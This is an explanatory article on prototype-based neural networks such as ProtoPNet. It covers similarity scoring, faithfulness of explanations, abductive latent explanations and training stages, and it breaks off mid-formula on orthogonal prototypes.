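# Prototype-based networks: how they explain predictions by similarity, and why prototypes in latent space are hard to inspect

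## What is a prototype-based network?

A prototype-based network is a neural network that classifies an input by measuring its similarity to a set of learned examples, called prototypes, and adding up the weighted similarities. Each prototype usually corresponds to one training example or part of one, so a user can look up which known examples counted towards a decision, and how heavily. Most such networks classify images. The best-known design is ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), which Chen, Li and colleagues built to identify bird species in photographs (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). Bird identification has remained the standard test.

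### From a photograph to a species name

A *classifier* is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, it might take a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a small brown North American bird, and return one of 200 species. The program receives the photograph as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. Two pictures of the same bird taken a second apart can differ in nearly every one of these numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, note that methods which measure distances between raw pixels tend to perform poorly.

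The network therefore first converts the photograph using an *encoder*, or backbone, a stack of layers in which each layer recombines the numbers from the layer before. ProtoPNet's encoder is a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the whole image. The stack outputs a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. The space that contains these vectors is the *latent space*, and each of the 49 vectors is a *latent patch*. Training sets the filters so that the vectors help tell species apart, but nobody decides in advance what any single number in them should represent.

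Laid over the photograph, the grid gives each latent patch a square 32 pixels wide, and it is tempting to read the vector as a description of that square. In fact it depends on a larger area, its *receptive field*: the part of the input that can influence it. The receptive field grows with every layer, because each filter gathers values from several neighbouring positions, which themselves gathered values from several neighbours. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width as

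$$r_0 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big( (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i \Big) + 1,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the number of positions by which the filter in layer $i$ moves at each step. Two layers with filters three pixels wide, moving one pixel at a time, give 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 pixels. If the first filter moves two pixels at a time, the result is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. For VGG-16, one of the encoders that Chen and colleagues used, the sum comes to 212 pixels, nearly the full width of the photograph.

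That figure is an upper limit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the output far more than pixels near its edge, because they reach it along many more paths. In the simplified networks the paper analysed, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The effective area, meaning the part of the field that matters in practice, widens only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field widens in proportion to the number of layers. The paper also found that the effective area grows during training.

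After the encoder, the network has to turn latent patches into a choice of species. It computes one number per species, the *class score* or logit, and picks the species with the highest. To express the scores as probabilities it applies the *softmax* function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}.$$

With only three species and scores of 5, 3 and 2, softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. The percentages for the three bird species add up to 100 (rounding aside) whatever the picture shows, even if it is a photograph of a teapot.

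### "This looks like that"

Prototypes come between the latent patches and the class scores. ProtoPNet compares each latent patch with stored vectors, one of which might come from the head of a clay-colored sparrow in the training set. An ordinary classifier instead multiplies the latent numbers by learned weights, without using any particular training photograph. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), which covers several such prototype-based designs, defines the *prototype activation* as the highest similarity between a prototype and any latent patch of the image. In Chen and colleagues' example, the sparrow photograph scores 3.954 on a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a close relative. The class score is a weighted sum of these activations.

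This is a form of *case-based reasoning*, which decides a new case by its resemblance to old ones. Chen and colleagues liken it to the way radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images. Its explanations take the form "this part of the bird looks like that part of a known bird", which gave the paper its title. They can also show where a decision is uncertain. Handwritten 4s and 9s are easy to confuse, and Li and colleagues expect a doubtful 9 to lie close to prototypes of both digits, which a user could then compare.

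### Built-in and post hoc explanations

A *post hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied after training to a network that was not designed to provide one. A common example is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affected the output. A *built-in* explanation consists of quantities that the network uses to make its decision. For example, ProtoPNet displays the same similarity scores that it adds up to make its prediction.

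The best-known argument for building explanations into a model comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of both ProtoPNet and the earlier network of Li and colleagues. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that if a post hoc explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be equal to the model, and one could discard the model and keep the explanation. Any other post hoc explanation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

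Agreement on the outputs would not be enough either, because two models can reach the same answers from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern by using them and not race itself.

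Saliency maps fail in another way because they show which pixels influenced a prediction but not how the network used them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Li and colleagues write that it may be easy to construct several convincing but conflicting post hoc explanations of a single decision, none of them correct.

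Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She has good evidence for tables of meaningful variables. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Her evidence is weaker for images, where her main example is the prototype networks from her own group. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six encoders on cropped bird photographs, and its accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above that of the same encoder without prototypes to 3.5 points below. These results are close, but they hardly refute the trade-off. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on the ProtoPNet family and still list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons practitioners seldom choose these models over black boxes.

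Some methods extract prototypes from a network that was trained without them, so a prototype-based explanation is not always built into the network. *OPAL* (2026) describes two such methods, both of which leave the network's predictions unchanged. One factorises the weights of the final classification layer, and the other, EPIC, separates the channels of the last layer with an invertible transformation. Both give users pictures much like ProtoPNet's.

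### Three things called a prototype

Li and colleagues call the word "prototype" overloaded, and a reader who searches for "prototype networks" will find papers on quite different subjects.

In few-shot learning, a prototype is a class average. The task there is to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, run those examples through an encoder $f$ and take the mean of the resulting vectors,

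$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i),$$

where $S_k$ is the set of examples of class $k$. A new image goes to the class with the nearest mean, and a softmax over the negative distances supplies the probabilities. On five-way tests with small photographs, their network reached 49.4% accuracy from one example per class and 68.2% from five. No actual photograph need correspond to the mean, and the method does not require one, because its purpose is to learn from little data. The usual short name for this design is ProtoNet, one letter away from ProtoPNet.

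Statisticians have used "prototype" to mean a selected training example. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, wanted a short list of cases that would give a specialist a good sense of a large data set. Their method selects examples with many neighbours of their own class and few of any other, while keeping the list as short as possible. From 7,291 scanned handwritten digits, it picked some 7s with a serif and some without, avoided 7s that could pass for a 1, and chose many more 0s than 1s because people write 0 in more ways. It gives a new digit the class of the nearest prototype. Everything in this method can be inspected because the prototypes are pictures and the analyst chooses how to measure distance.

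From here on, "prototype" means a learned vector tied to a training example, as in the networks of Li, Chen and their successors. Training adjusts these vectors in latent space together with the encoder. ProtoPNet then replaces each vector with the nearest latent patch from a real training image of the same class, so every prototype has a matching photograph. Bien and Tibshirani's prototypes were real training examples from the start. ProtoPNet adds a learned measure of distance, which improves on comparing raw pixels but which no analyst chose.

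A learned prototype can represent a whole input or part of one. Li and colleagues used 15 whole-image prototypes for handwritten digits, displayed them with a decoder (a second network that turns latent vectors back into pictures), and classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly. Comparing whole images suits digits, which are centred in the frame, but birds appear in different poses and can be hidden by branches. ProtoPNet uses part prototypes, which let it match a bird's head with one training photograph and its wing with another. Elhadri and colleagues use "part-prototype" only for this kind, though they also shorten it to "prototype".

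### The bird photographs

Most of the experiments use one dataset, CUB-200-2011. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 images for most species. They collected the photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to filter and annotate them. Each image is labelled with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. Identifying the species is hard because some pairs, including many sparrows, look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers, while two photographs of one species can differ greatly in pose and light. The dataset's first baseline method correctly identified 10.3% of the birds from uncropped images, and a simpler classifier given the true positions of the parts identified 17.3%. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% on cropped images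 by summing the class scores of several ProtoPNets.

ProtoPNet learns from the species labels alone, without the part positions. Researchers can use them afterwards to check whether a prototype thought to represent heads does match heads.

Caltech, which hosts the data, warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large image collection on which many encoders are first trained. ProtoPNet's encoders start from ImageNet filters, so its accuracy on these birds may be somewhat inflated. The overlap should distort comparisons less when the networks start from the same filters. Birds also suit part prototypes about as well as any subject could, because all 200 species share one body plan with named parts. Elhadri and colleagues find part prototypes underexplored outside such fine-grained recognition tasks.

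### Where these networks are in use

Of the 53 papers in that survey, 42 deal with images, four with sequences and two with text. Researchers have applied the models in medicine and finance, but Elhadri and colleagues conclude that adoption remains limited. Their yearly count, which includes only papers from leading venues that cite ProtoPNet, peaked in 2023. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, accepted prototypes in every sense, including class averages, and found 486 studies that use them on medical images, with 42 from 2023, 79 from 2024 and 129 from 2025. Many of these studies use prototypes to cope with scarce labels, not to explain predictions to clinicians. New uses also continue to appear outside medicine. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) uses prototypes of horns and facial markings, and represents each one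 as a set of vectors because such features form irregular shapes.

### The problem with the pictures

The last step of ProtoPNet is a weighted sum of similarities, which anyone can check with a calculator. The similarities are much harder to check because each depends on the distance between two latent vectors, which people cannot read. The user instead sees a rectangle from a training photograph and a marked region on the new one. These pictures explain the prediction only as well as they match the vectors. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, point out that the similarity in a marked region often depends on parts of the image outside it. Elhadri and colleagues observe that even when the region is right, the score does not show whether colour, shape or texture made the two vectors similar.

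Rudin's argument against post hoc explanation therefore supports the sum more firmly than the pictures. Le and colleagues similarly write that comparison with prototypes does not alone make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier, and that faithfulness must be tested separately. Of the 101 medical papers they examined most closely, 26 offer explicit explanations by part or by case, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful.

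## How does ProtoPNet turn similarities into a prediction?

ProtoPNet calculates the distances between an image's latent patches and the network's prototypes, converts them to similarities, and takes maximums before computing the final sum. Each of these steps affects how a user should read the displayed scores. For a photograph of a bird, the encoder produces a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches. Chen and colleagues give every species ten prototypes, so a network for 200 species stores 2,000. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch, so the network can compare the two number by number.

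### From distances to class scores

The network first measures the squared distance between each latent patch $z$ and each prototype $p_j$:

$$d^2 = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 = \sum_i (z_i - p_{j,i})^2.$$

For one photograph, this gives 49 × 2,000 = 98,000 distances. The encoder's last layer maps every latent number to the range from 0 to 1, so the squared distance between two vectors of 128 numbers is at most 128.

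The network then converts each distance into a similarity,

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where the logarithm is the natural one and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when a patch and a prototype coincide.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which is the prototype's activation $a_j$. A wing prototype therefore counts once, whether one patch resembles it or five do. Position does not affect the score either, so a patch that resembles a head adds as much at the bottom of the picture as at the top.

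Finally, the network computes a score for each species $k$,

$$v_k = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\, a_j,$$

and softmax turns the 200 scores into probabilities. The sum for each species runs over all 2,000 activations, including the 1,990 from other species' prototypes.

### A toy example

Suppose there are only two species, A and B, with two prototypes each, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.0001. The table gives the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest latent patch of a new photograph.

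| Prototype | Squared distance | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| A, second | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| B, first | 1 | 0.69 |
| B, second | 4 | 0.22 |

Chen and colleagues start with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. Species A then scores 4.61 + 2.40 − 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.22), which comes to 6.54 using the unrounded similarities, and species B scores −2.58. Softmax converts these scores to a probability of 99.99% for A. If the negative weights are set to zero, the scores are 7.00 and 0.92, and A's probability is 99.8%.

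The logarithm makes near-exact matches score much higher than loose ones. When the squared distance is well below 1 but still well above $\varepsilon$, cutting it to a tenth adds about 2.3 points, the natural logarithm of 10. In the table, reducing the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.21 points, while reducing it from 4 to 1 adds only 0.47. If the score fell linearly with squared distance, the second reduction would add 33 times as much as the first.

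As a result, a single match at a squared distance of 0.001 scores 6.81, more than nine matches at a squared distance of 1 combined. This suits explanations of the form "this looks like that", because a few close resemblances can outweigh many vague ones. As the distance grows, the similarity approaches zero but never becomes negative, so a missing part adds almost nothing to its species' score without lowering it.

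### What the negative weights do

In the toy example the negative weights widened A's lead from 6.09 to 9.13, exactly one and a half times. The same thing happens with any number of species, as long as every weight to another species is −0.5. Write $S_k$ for the sum of the activations of species $k$'s own prototypes and $T$ for the sum of all activations. Then

$$v_k = S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T.$$

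The term $0.5\,T$ is the same for every species, so it does not affect the softmax output. Equal negative weights therefore raise the top species' probability but never change which species scores highest.

The weights between a prototype and other species can change the predicted species once they differ from one another, which happens in the last stage of training. In that stage, Chen and colleagues refit all the weights with a penalty that pushes these ones towards zero. They wanted the network to rely less on arguments like "this bird is species B because it does not look like species A", which a user would find harder to follow than a direct resemblance.

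Small leftover weights can still add up. If each of the 1,990 prototypes from other species had an activation of 0.5 and a weight of −0.001, together they would lower the score by about one point, even though no single one would seem worth showing to a user.

### Reading a real score sheet

Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype of that species matches the bird's head with a similarity of 6.499, and another matches its wing with 4.392. If both weights were exactly 1, these two prototypes would contribute 10.891 points to the species' total. The network adds the contributions of the remaining prototypes, then repeats the calculation for the other 199 species. The red-bellied woodpecker gets the highest total.

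The two similarities are harder to interpret than to add. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, they correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The head is therefore about three times closer to its prototype than the wing is, but its score is only one and a half times as high. The scale also depends on $\varepsilon$, so a perfect match scores 9.21 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and 6.91 when it is 0.001. To judge whether 6.499 is high, a user needs something to compare it with, such as the score for the head of the closest rival species.

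### Accuracy, then and now

The original paper's accuracy figures date from 2019. The table shows the percentage of cropped bird photographs that each network identified correctly, averaged over three training runs.

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Same encoder, no prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
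| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

Prototypes helped the two VGG encoders, which had the weakest results without them, and cost the four stronger encoders between 0.3 and 3.5 points.

The combined model that reached 84.8% consists of three ProtoPNets, built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. It came close to B-CNN, an ordinary network that scored 85.1% on cropped images. The combined model's score for each species is still a sum of weighted similarities, but it now uses 30 prototypes per species, or 6,000 in all. Comparing it with three ordinary networks combined in the same way would be a fairer test of how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes. Accuracy was lower on full photographs, where three single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7% and their combination scored 80.8%.

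*OPAL*, a 2026 paper that proposes its own prototype network, gives a more recent comparison. Its baseline, a ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder without prototypes, identifies 84.2% of the birds. The paper lists ProtoPNet at 79.2%, but that is exactly the 2019 result for ResNet-34, so the five-point gap probably reflects an older encoder as well as the prototypes. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, trained a ProtoPNet that reached 83.9%.

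Several later designs in OPAL's comparison match or slightly beat the baseline on birds, including TesNet at 84.6%, ProtoPool at 85.5% and OPAL at 85.6%. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, however, ProtoPNet scores 7.9 points below the baseline, and OPAL is the only one of the nine prototype networks to beat the baseline.

The distance formula may account for part of ProtoPNet's shortfall. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, replaced it with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. That change alone made the original ProtoPNet competitive with the best prototype networks on many encoders and datasets, and less sensitive to training settings.

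### Do the prototypes on display settle the prediction?

Nobody reads 2,000 activations, so a user normally sees only the highest few. The full list determines the prediction, but the short one may not. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, demonstrate the problem with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, which they label for the reader's convenience:

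| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First photo | Second photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first photo scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If it displays only the top prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal beak, with an activation of 8. The second photo has the same top prototype with the same activation, so it gets the same explanation. But it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin.

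Soria and colleagues want explanations that rule this out. They start from the *abductive explanation*, an idea from formal logic: a condition that the current input meets, and that guarantees the same prediction for every other input that meets it. Earlier work on images stated the condition in terms of pixels. It needed slow automated provers, and a scattered set of pixels means little to a person anyway. An *abductive latent explanation* puts the condition on the latent representation instead. If $f$ is the encoder, $v$ the photograph, $c$ its predicted class and $\phi$ the condition, then every image $x$ must satisfy

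$$\phi\big(f(x), f(v)\big) \Rightarrow \text{the network assigns } x \text{ to class } c.$$

The simplest version builds the condition from the highest activations:

1. Put the prototype with the highest activation on a list.
2. Assume that every unlisted activation could be anything from zero up to the smallest activation on the list.
3. For each rival class, give the unlisted activations the values that help the rival most. A prototype gets the top of its range if it favours the rival over the predicted class, and zero if it favours the predicted class.
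4. If the predicted class still beats every rival, stop. Otherwise, list the next-highest prototype and check again.

The class scores are weighted sums, so the worst case always lies at one end of each range and can be checked with simple arithmetic. For the first penguin photo, the royal beak alone does not guarantee the prediction, because the three prototypes that favour emperors could each have an activation as high as 8, which would give the emperor 216 points against the royal penguin's 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, with its activation of 3, lowers the limit on all remaining activations to 3. The emperor can then score at most 81, while the royal penguin has 95, so the two activations together guarantee the prediction.

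The second item on that list is evidence for the losing class. It is included because it is low. Once the user knows that the second-best match is only 3, they can rule out the emperor class catching up. An ordinary ProtoPNet explanation aims to show how the input resembles the winning class, but a guarantee must also limit the scores the other classes could have reached.

### How many activations a guarantee takes

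For real networks the lists are long. In an early experiment, Soria, Chihani and colleagues, in *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, used a ProtoPNet with 68% accuracy on birds. The ten highest activations never guaranteed its prediction, and on average the list needed 427 of the 2,000. Their later paper trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class:

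| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Average list | When correct | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Car models | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Small photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
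| Small photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations for these networks are misleading, but the average list lengths don't quite establish this. Lists for correct predictions on cars average only 12.3 entries, so ten prototypes may well be enough for many of those photographs. For birds, the average list is more than twenty times as long as a ten-prototype explanation. Wrong predictions need longer lists than correct ones on every dataset where the paper could compare them, and Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long list could serve as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

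The explanations are long partly because the method guards against combinations of activations that no photograph could produce. In the worst case for a bird, all ten prototypes of a rival species might be at the upper limit together, even if they are so far apart in latent space that no set of patches could match them all that well. A short list can therefore fail the check even when no real photograph has the same explanation and a different prediction.

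The 2025 paper also tests a stricter method that uses geometry to exclude some of these cases. The distances between prototypes are known, so a patch's distance to one prototype limits its distance to all the others. If a patch is 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is 2 from a second, the patch must be between 1.9 and 2.1 from the second, so its similarity to the second must be between 0.20 and 0.24. The algorithm adds such patch-prototype pairs until they guarantee the prediction, then removes any that are unnecessary.

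On CIFAR-10 this reduces the average list length from 41.4 to 8.7, and on CIFAR-100 from 896.6 to 323.2. The encoder for those datasets produces a single latent patch per image, so the two methods count the same thing. For the bird images, which have 49 patches each, a correct prediction still takes 671 pairs on average. For the wrong predictions in the sample, the algorithm had to list all 98,000 pairs.

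Much of the rest comes from the networks themselves. If a ProtoPNet's weights were exactly 1 between each prototype and its own species and 0 everywhere else, and a photograph's ten highest activations all belonged to the predicted species, those ten would guarantee the prediction, because none of a rival's ten activations could exceed the smallest of them. In a real ProtoPNet, some of the predicted species' own prototypes may match poorly and rank far down the list, and small leftover weights between prototypes and other species let every prototype slightly affect every species.

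*Beyond $L_2$* supports the second explanation. On birds, the average list falls from 314 activations for ProtoPNet to 95 for a version with Gaussian prototypes, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net allows no negative weights and sets most of the others to zero, so the prototypes with a positive weight for the predicted species determine its score, and nothing off the list can lower it. PIP-Net's list length has a standard deviation of 38, so some photographs need far more than 18 activations. The improvement over ProtoPNet is also smaller on flowers, where the best method needs 103 activations and ProtoPNet needs 199.

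*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) describes a network that needs only one prototype activation to classify an image. If every class has one prototype and all prototypes have the same weight, the network predicts the class whose prototype has the highest activation. The user then has only one comparison to check, but the whole explanation depends on that comparison being good.

Soria and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem with ProtoPNet is a disorganised latent space, in which prototypes of different species are not clearly separated, even though training aims partly to keep the latent patches of each species away from the prototypes of the others. No algorithm can produce short guarantees in such a space.

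## How are the prototypes learned?

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages. First, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. Each prototype then takes the value of a real latent patch. Finally, an optimiser refits the weights between prototypes and species. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) follows the same stages and repeats the second every few training cycles.

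### Stage one: shaping the latent space

Gradient descent works on a *loss*, a number that is high when the network does badly. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then changes all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. In this stage the parameters are the encoder's filters and the 2,000 prototype vectors. The last-layer weights stay at their starting values of 1 and −0.5. The loss has three terms:

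$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}.$$

The first term is the *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct species. For one photograph, the negative logarithm is 0.05 if that probability is 95% and 2.3 if it is 10%. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the other two terms.

The *cluster cost* is

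$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2,$$

where $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the species $y_i$ of training image $i$, and $z$ runs over that image's latent patches. It is low when every image has at least one patch close to at least one prototype of its own species. Cross-entropy alone would not ensure this, because it depends only on differences between class scores. A network could classify well with prototypes far from every latent patch, provided that the rival species' prototypes were farther still. Replacing such a prototype with a real patch would then move it a long way.

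The *separation cost* has the opposite sign and uses the prototypes of all other species:

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2.$$

The separation loss falls as the nearest prototype from another class moves away from the image's patches. Without this loss, a sparrow prototype could come to represent a plain brown wing that a dozen species share. Cross-entropy discourages this only to the extent that it harms classification, and the class's other nine prototypes may offset that harm.

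Chen and colleagues intend the weights of −0.5 to add to this pressure, but equal negative weights only widen the gaps between class scores, as the previous section showed. The new effect therefore comes from the separation cost.

### Stage two: projection

Gradient descent leaves each prototype at some point in latent space that need not match any photograph. *Projection* moves it to the nearest latent patch from a training image of its own species $k$:

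$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z\in Z_k}\lVert z-p_j\rVert,$$

where $Z_k$ contains all the latent patches of that species' training images. With about 30 training photographs per species and 49 patches in each, a bird prototype has roughly 1,470 candidates. The search adds little computation, but the move may change the network's predictions.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on that change. Take a photograph that the network classified correctly before projection. For each prototype, let $b$ be its old value, $a$ its new value and $z$ the photograph's nearest latent patch to $b$. The theorem assumes that, for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

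- $z$ is still the nearest patch after the prototype has moved.
- Each prototype of the correct species moves by at most $(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\lVert z-b\rVert$, and $\lVert z-b\rVert$ is at most $\sqrt{1-\delta}$.
- Each prototype of another species moves by at most $\theta\lVert z-b\rVert-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
- Every species has the same number of prototypes, $m'$, with weights of 1 to their own species and 0 to all others.

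Then the correct species' score falls by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and no other species' score rises by more than the same amount. If the top two scores are at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart, the prediction can't change.

The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ equals $2+\delta-\delta^2$, which is always above 2 and peaks at 2.25 when $\delta$ is one half. With ten prototypes per species, the bound therefore lies between 6.93 and 8.11, and the guarantee requires a gap of at least 13.9 points. In the woodpecker example, the head and wing together contributed only 10.9 points. With the stage-one weights of 1 and −0.5, all gaps are 1.5 times as large, so the required gap is at least 20.8 points.

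The published formula is looser than its assumptions require. It allows a score to change by 6.93 even if no prototype moves and the scores therefore stay the same. An activation falls only when the distance grows, and the second assumption lets the squared distance grow by a factor of at most $1+\delta$, so the activation falls by at most $\log(1+\delta)$. By similar reasoning, a rival's activation can rise by at most $-2\log(1-\theta)$. With ten prototypes and $\delta = 0.1$, the correct species loses at most 0.95 points and a rival gains at most 1.00. A gap of about 2 is therefore enough, whereas the published formula requires 14.7.

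The theorem's assumptions are a bigger limitation. At $\delta = 0.1$, a prototype of the correct species may move by only 5% of its distance from the photograph's nearest patch. All ten of that species' prototypes must also have a match at a squared distance of 0.9 or less, which may fail if a branch hides the bird's tail. Unless a prototype already equals the training patch that supplies its new value, the theorem doesn't cover even the photograph containing that patch, because the prototype moves the whole distance to it. That move is harmless, since it produces a perfect match.

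The theorem also does not apply to photographs that the network misclassified before projection. It covers only distances and scores, so it does not establish whether the chosen patch shows the feature that the prototype had come to represent.

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, measured the accuracy of their own network, ProtoPool, before and after projection. Across three encoders on birds and two on cars, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.5. ProtoPool has a different similarity function and far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, so the result doesn't transfer exactly, but it suggests that projection has little effect on accuracy when training has gone well.

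### Stage three: fitting the last layer

With the encoder and prototypes now fixed, the optimiser adjusts only the weights $w_{kj}$ between prototype $j$ and species $k$. It minimises

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda\sum_{k}\ \sum_{j:\,p_j\notin P_k}\lvert w_{kj}\rvert.$$

This problem is *convex*, meaning it has no false minima where the optimiser could get stuck. The penalty on cross-species weights uses absolute values, so its pull towards zero stays constant as a weight shrinks. It can therefore remove small weights that a squared penalty would leave in place. Chen and colleagues report that this stage improves accuracy further. Because it comes after projection, it can also compensate for some of the damage projection did.

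Chen and colleagues then include an optional, automatic clean-up that removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. These prototypes usually show background such as sky or leaves. Rymarczyk and colleagues list a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 encoder that kept 1,655 of its 2,000 bird prototypes.

### Prototype collapse

A species' ten prototypes should each provide different evidence, but ProtoPNet's loss has no term that encourages them to differ. The cluster cost is low as long as each image matches at least one prototype of its species. Cross-entropy falls when any of the correct species' prototypes activates more strongly, so if the head is the most reliable clue, each prototype can lower the loss by moving towards the head. When this happens, which is called *prototype collapse*, the score sheet lists the same match several times as if each were separate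 evidence.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class were often redundant and missed some of the object's distinct parts. Three of the ten snowmobile prototypes showed background. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), which builds each prototype from several movable parts, reports that without an extra penalty, the parts often duplicated one another.

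The usual remedy is to penalize prototypes that point in similar directions. *Pantypes* (2024) notes, however, that prototypes can be at right angles to one another and still represent only a small region of the data. Prototypes typically reach right angles early in training, after which a stronger penalty changes little.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that the cross-entropy term will eventually outweigh such penalties. They base this on *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in classifier training. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by moving the latent vectors of each class's images closer together until they approach a single class mean $\mu_c$. If every latent patch of a species ends up near $\mu_c$, so will all ten of its prototypes.

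Jia and colleagues overstate their case when they call this outcome inevitable. Their argument holds only if all patches of a species converge, including those showing the head and those showing the background, and they did not measure whether this happens. ProtoPNet's woodpecker had separate prototypes for its head and its wing, so ordinary training can end far from complete collapse.

### Keeping prototypes at right angles

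Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes it impossible for two prototypes of a species to coincide. It puts the $K$ prototypes of class $c$ in the columns of a matrix $U_c$ and requires

$$U_c^{\top}U_c = I_K,$$

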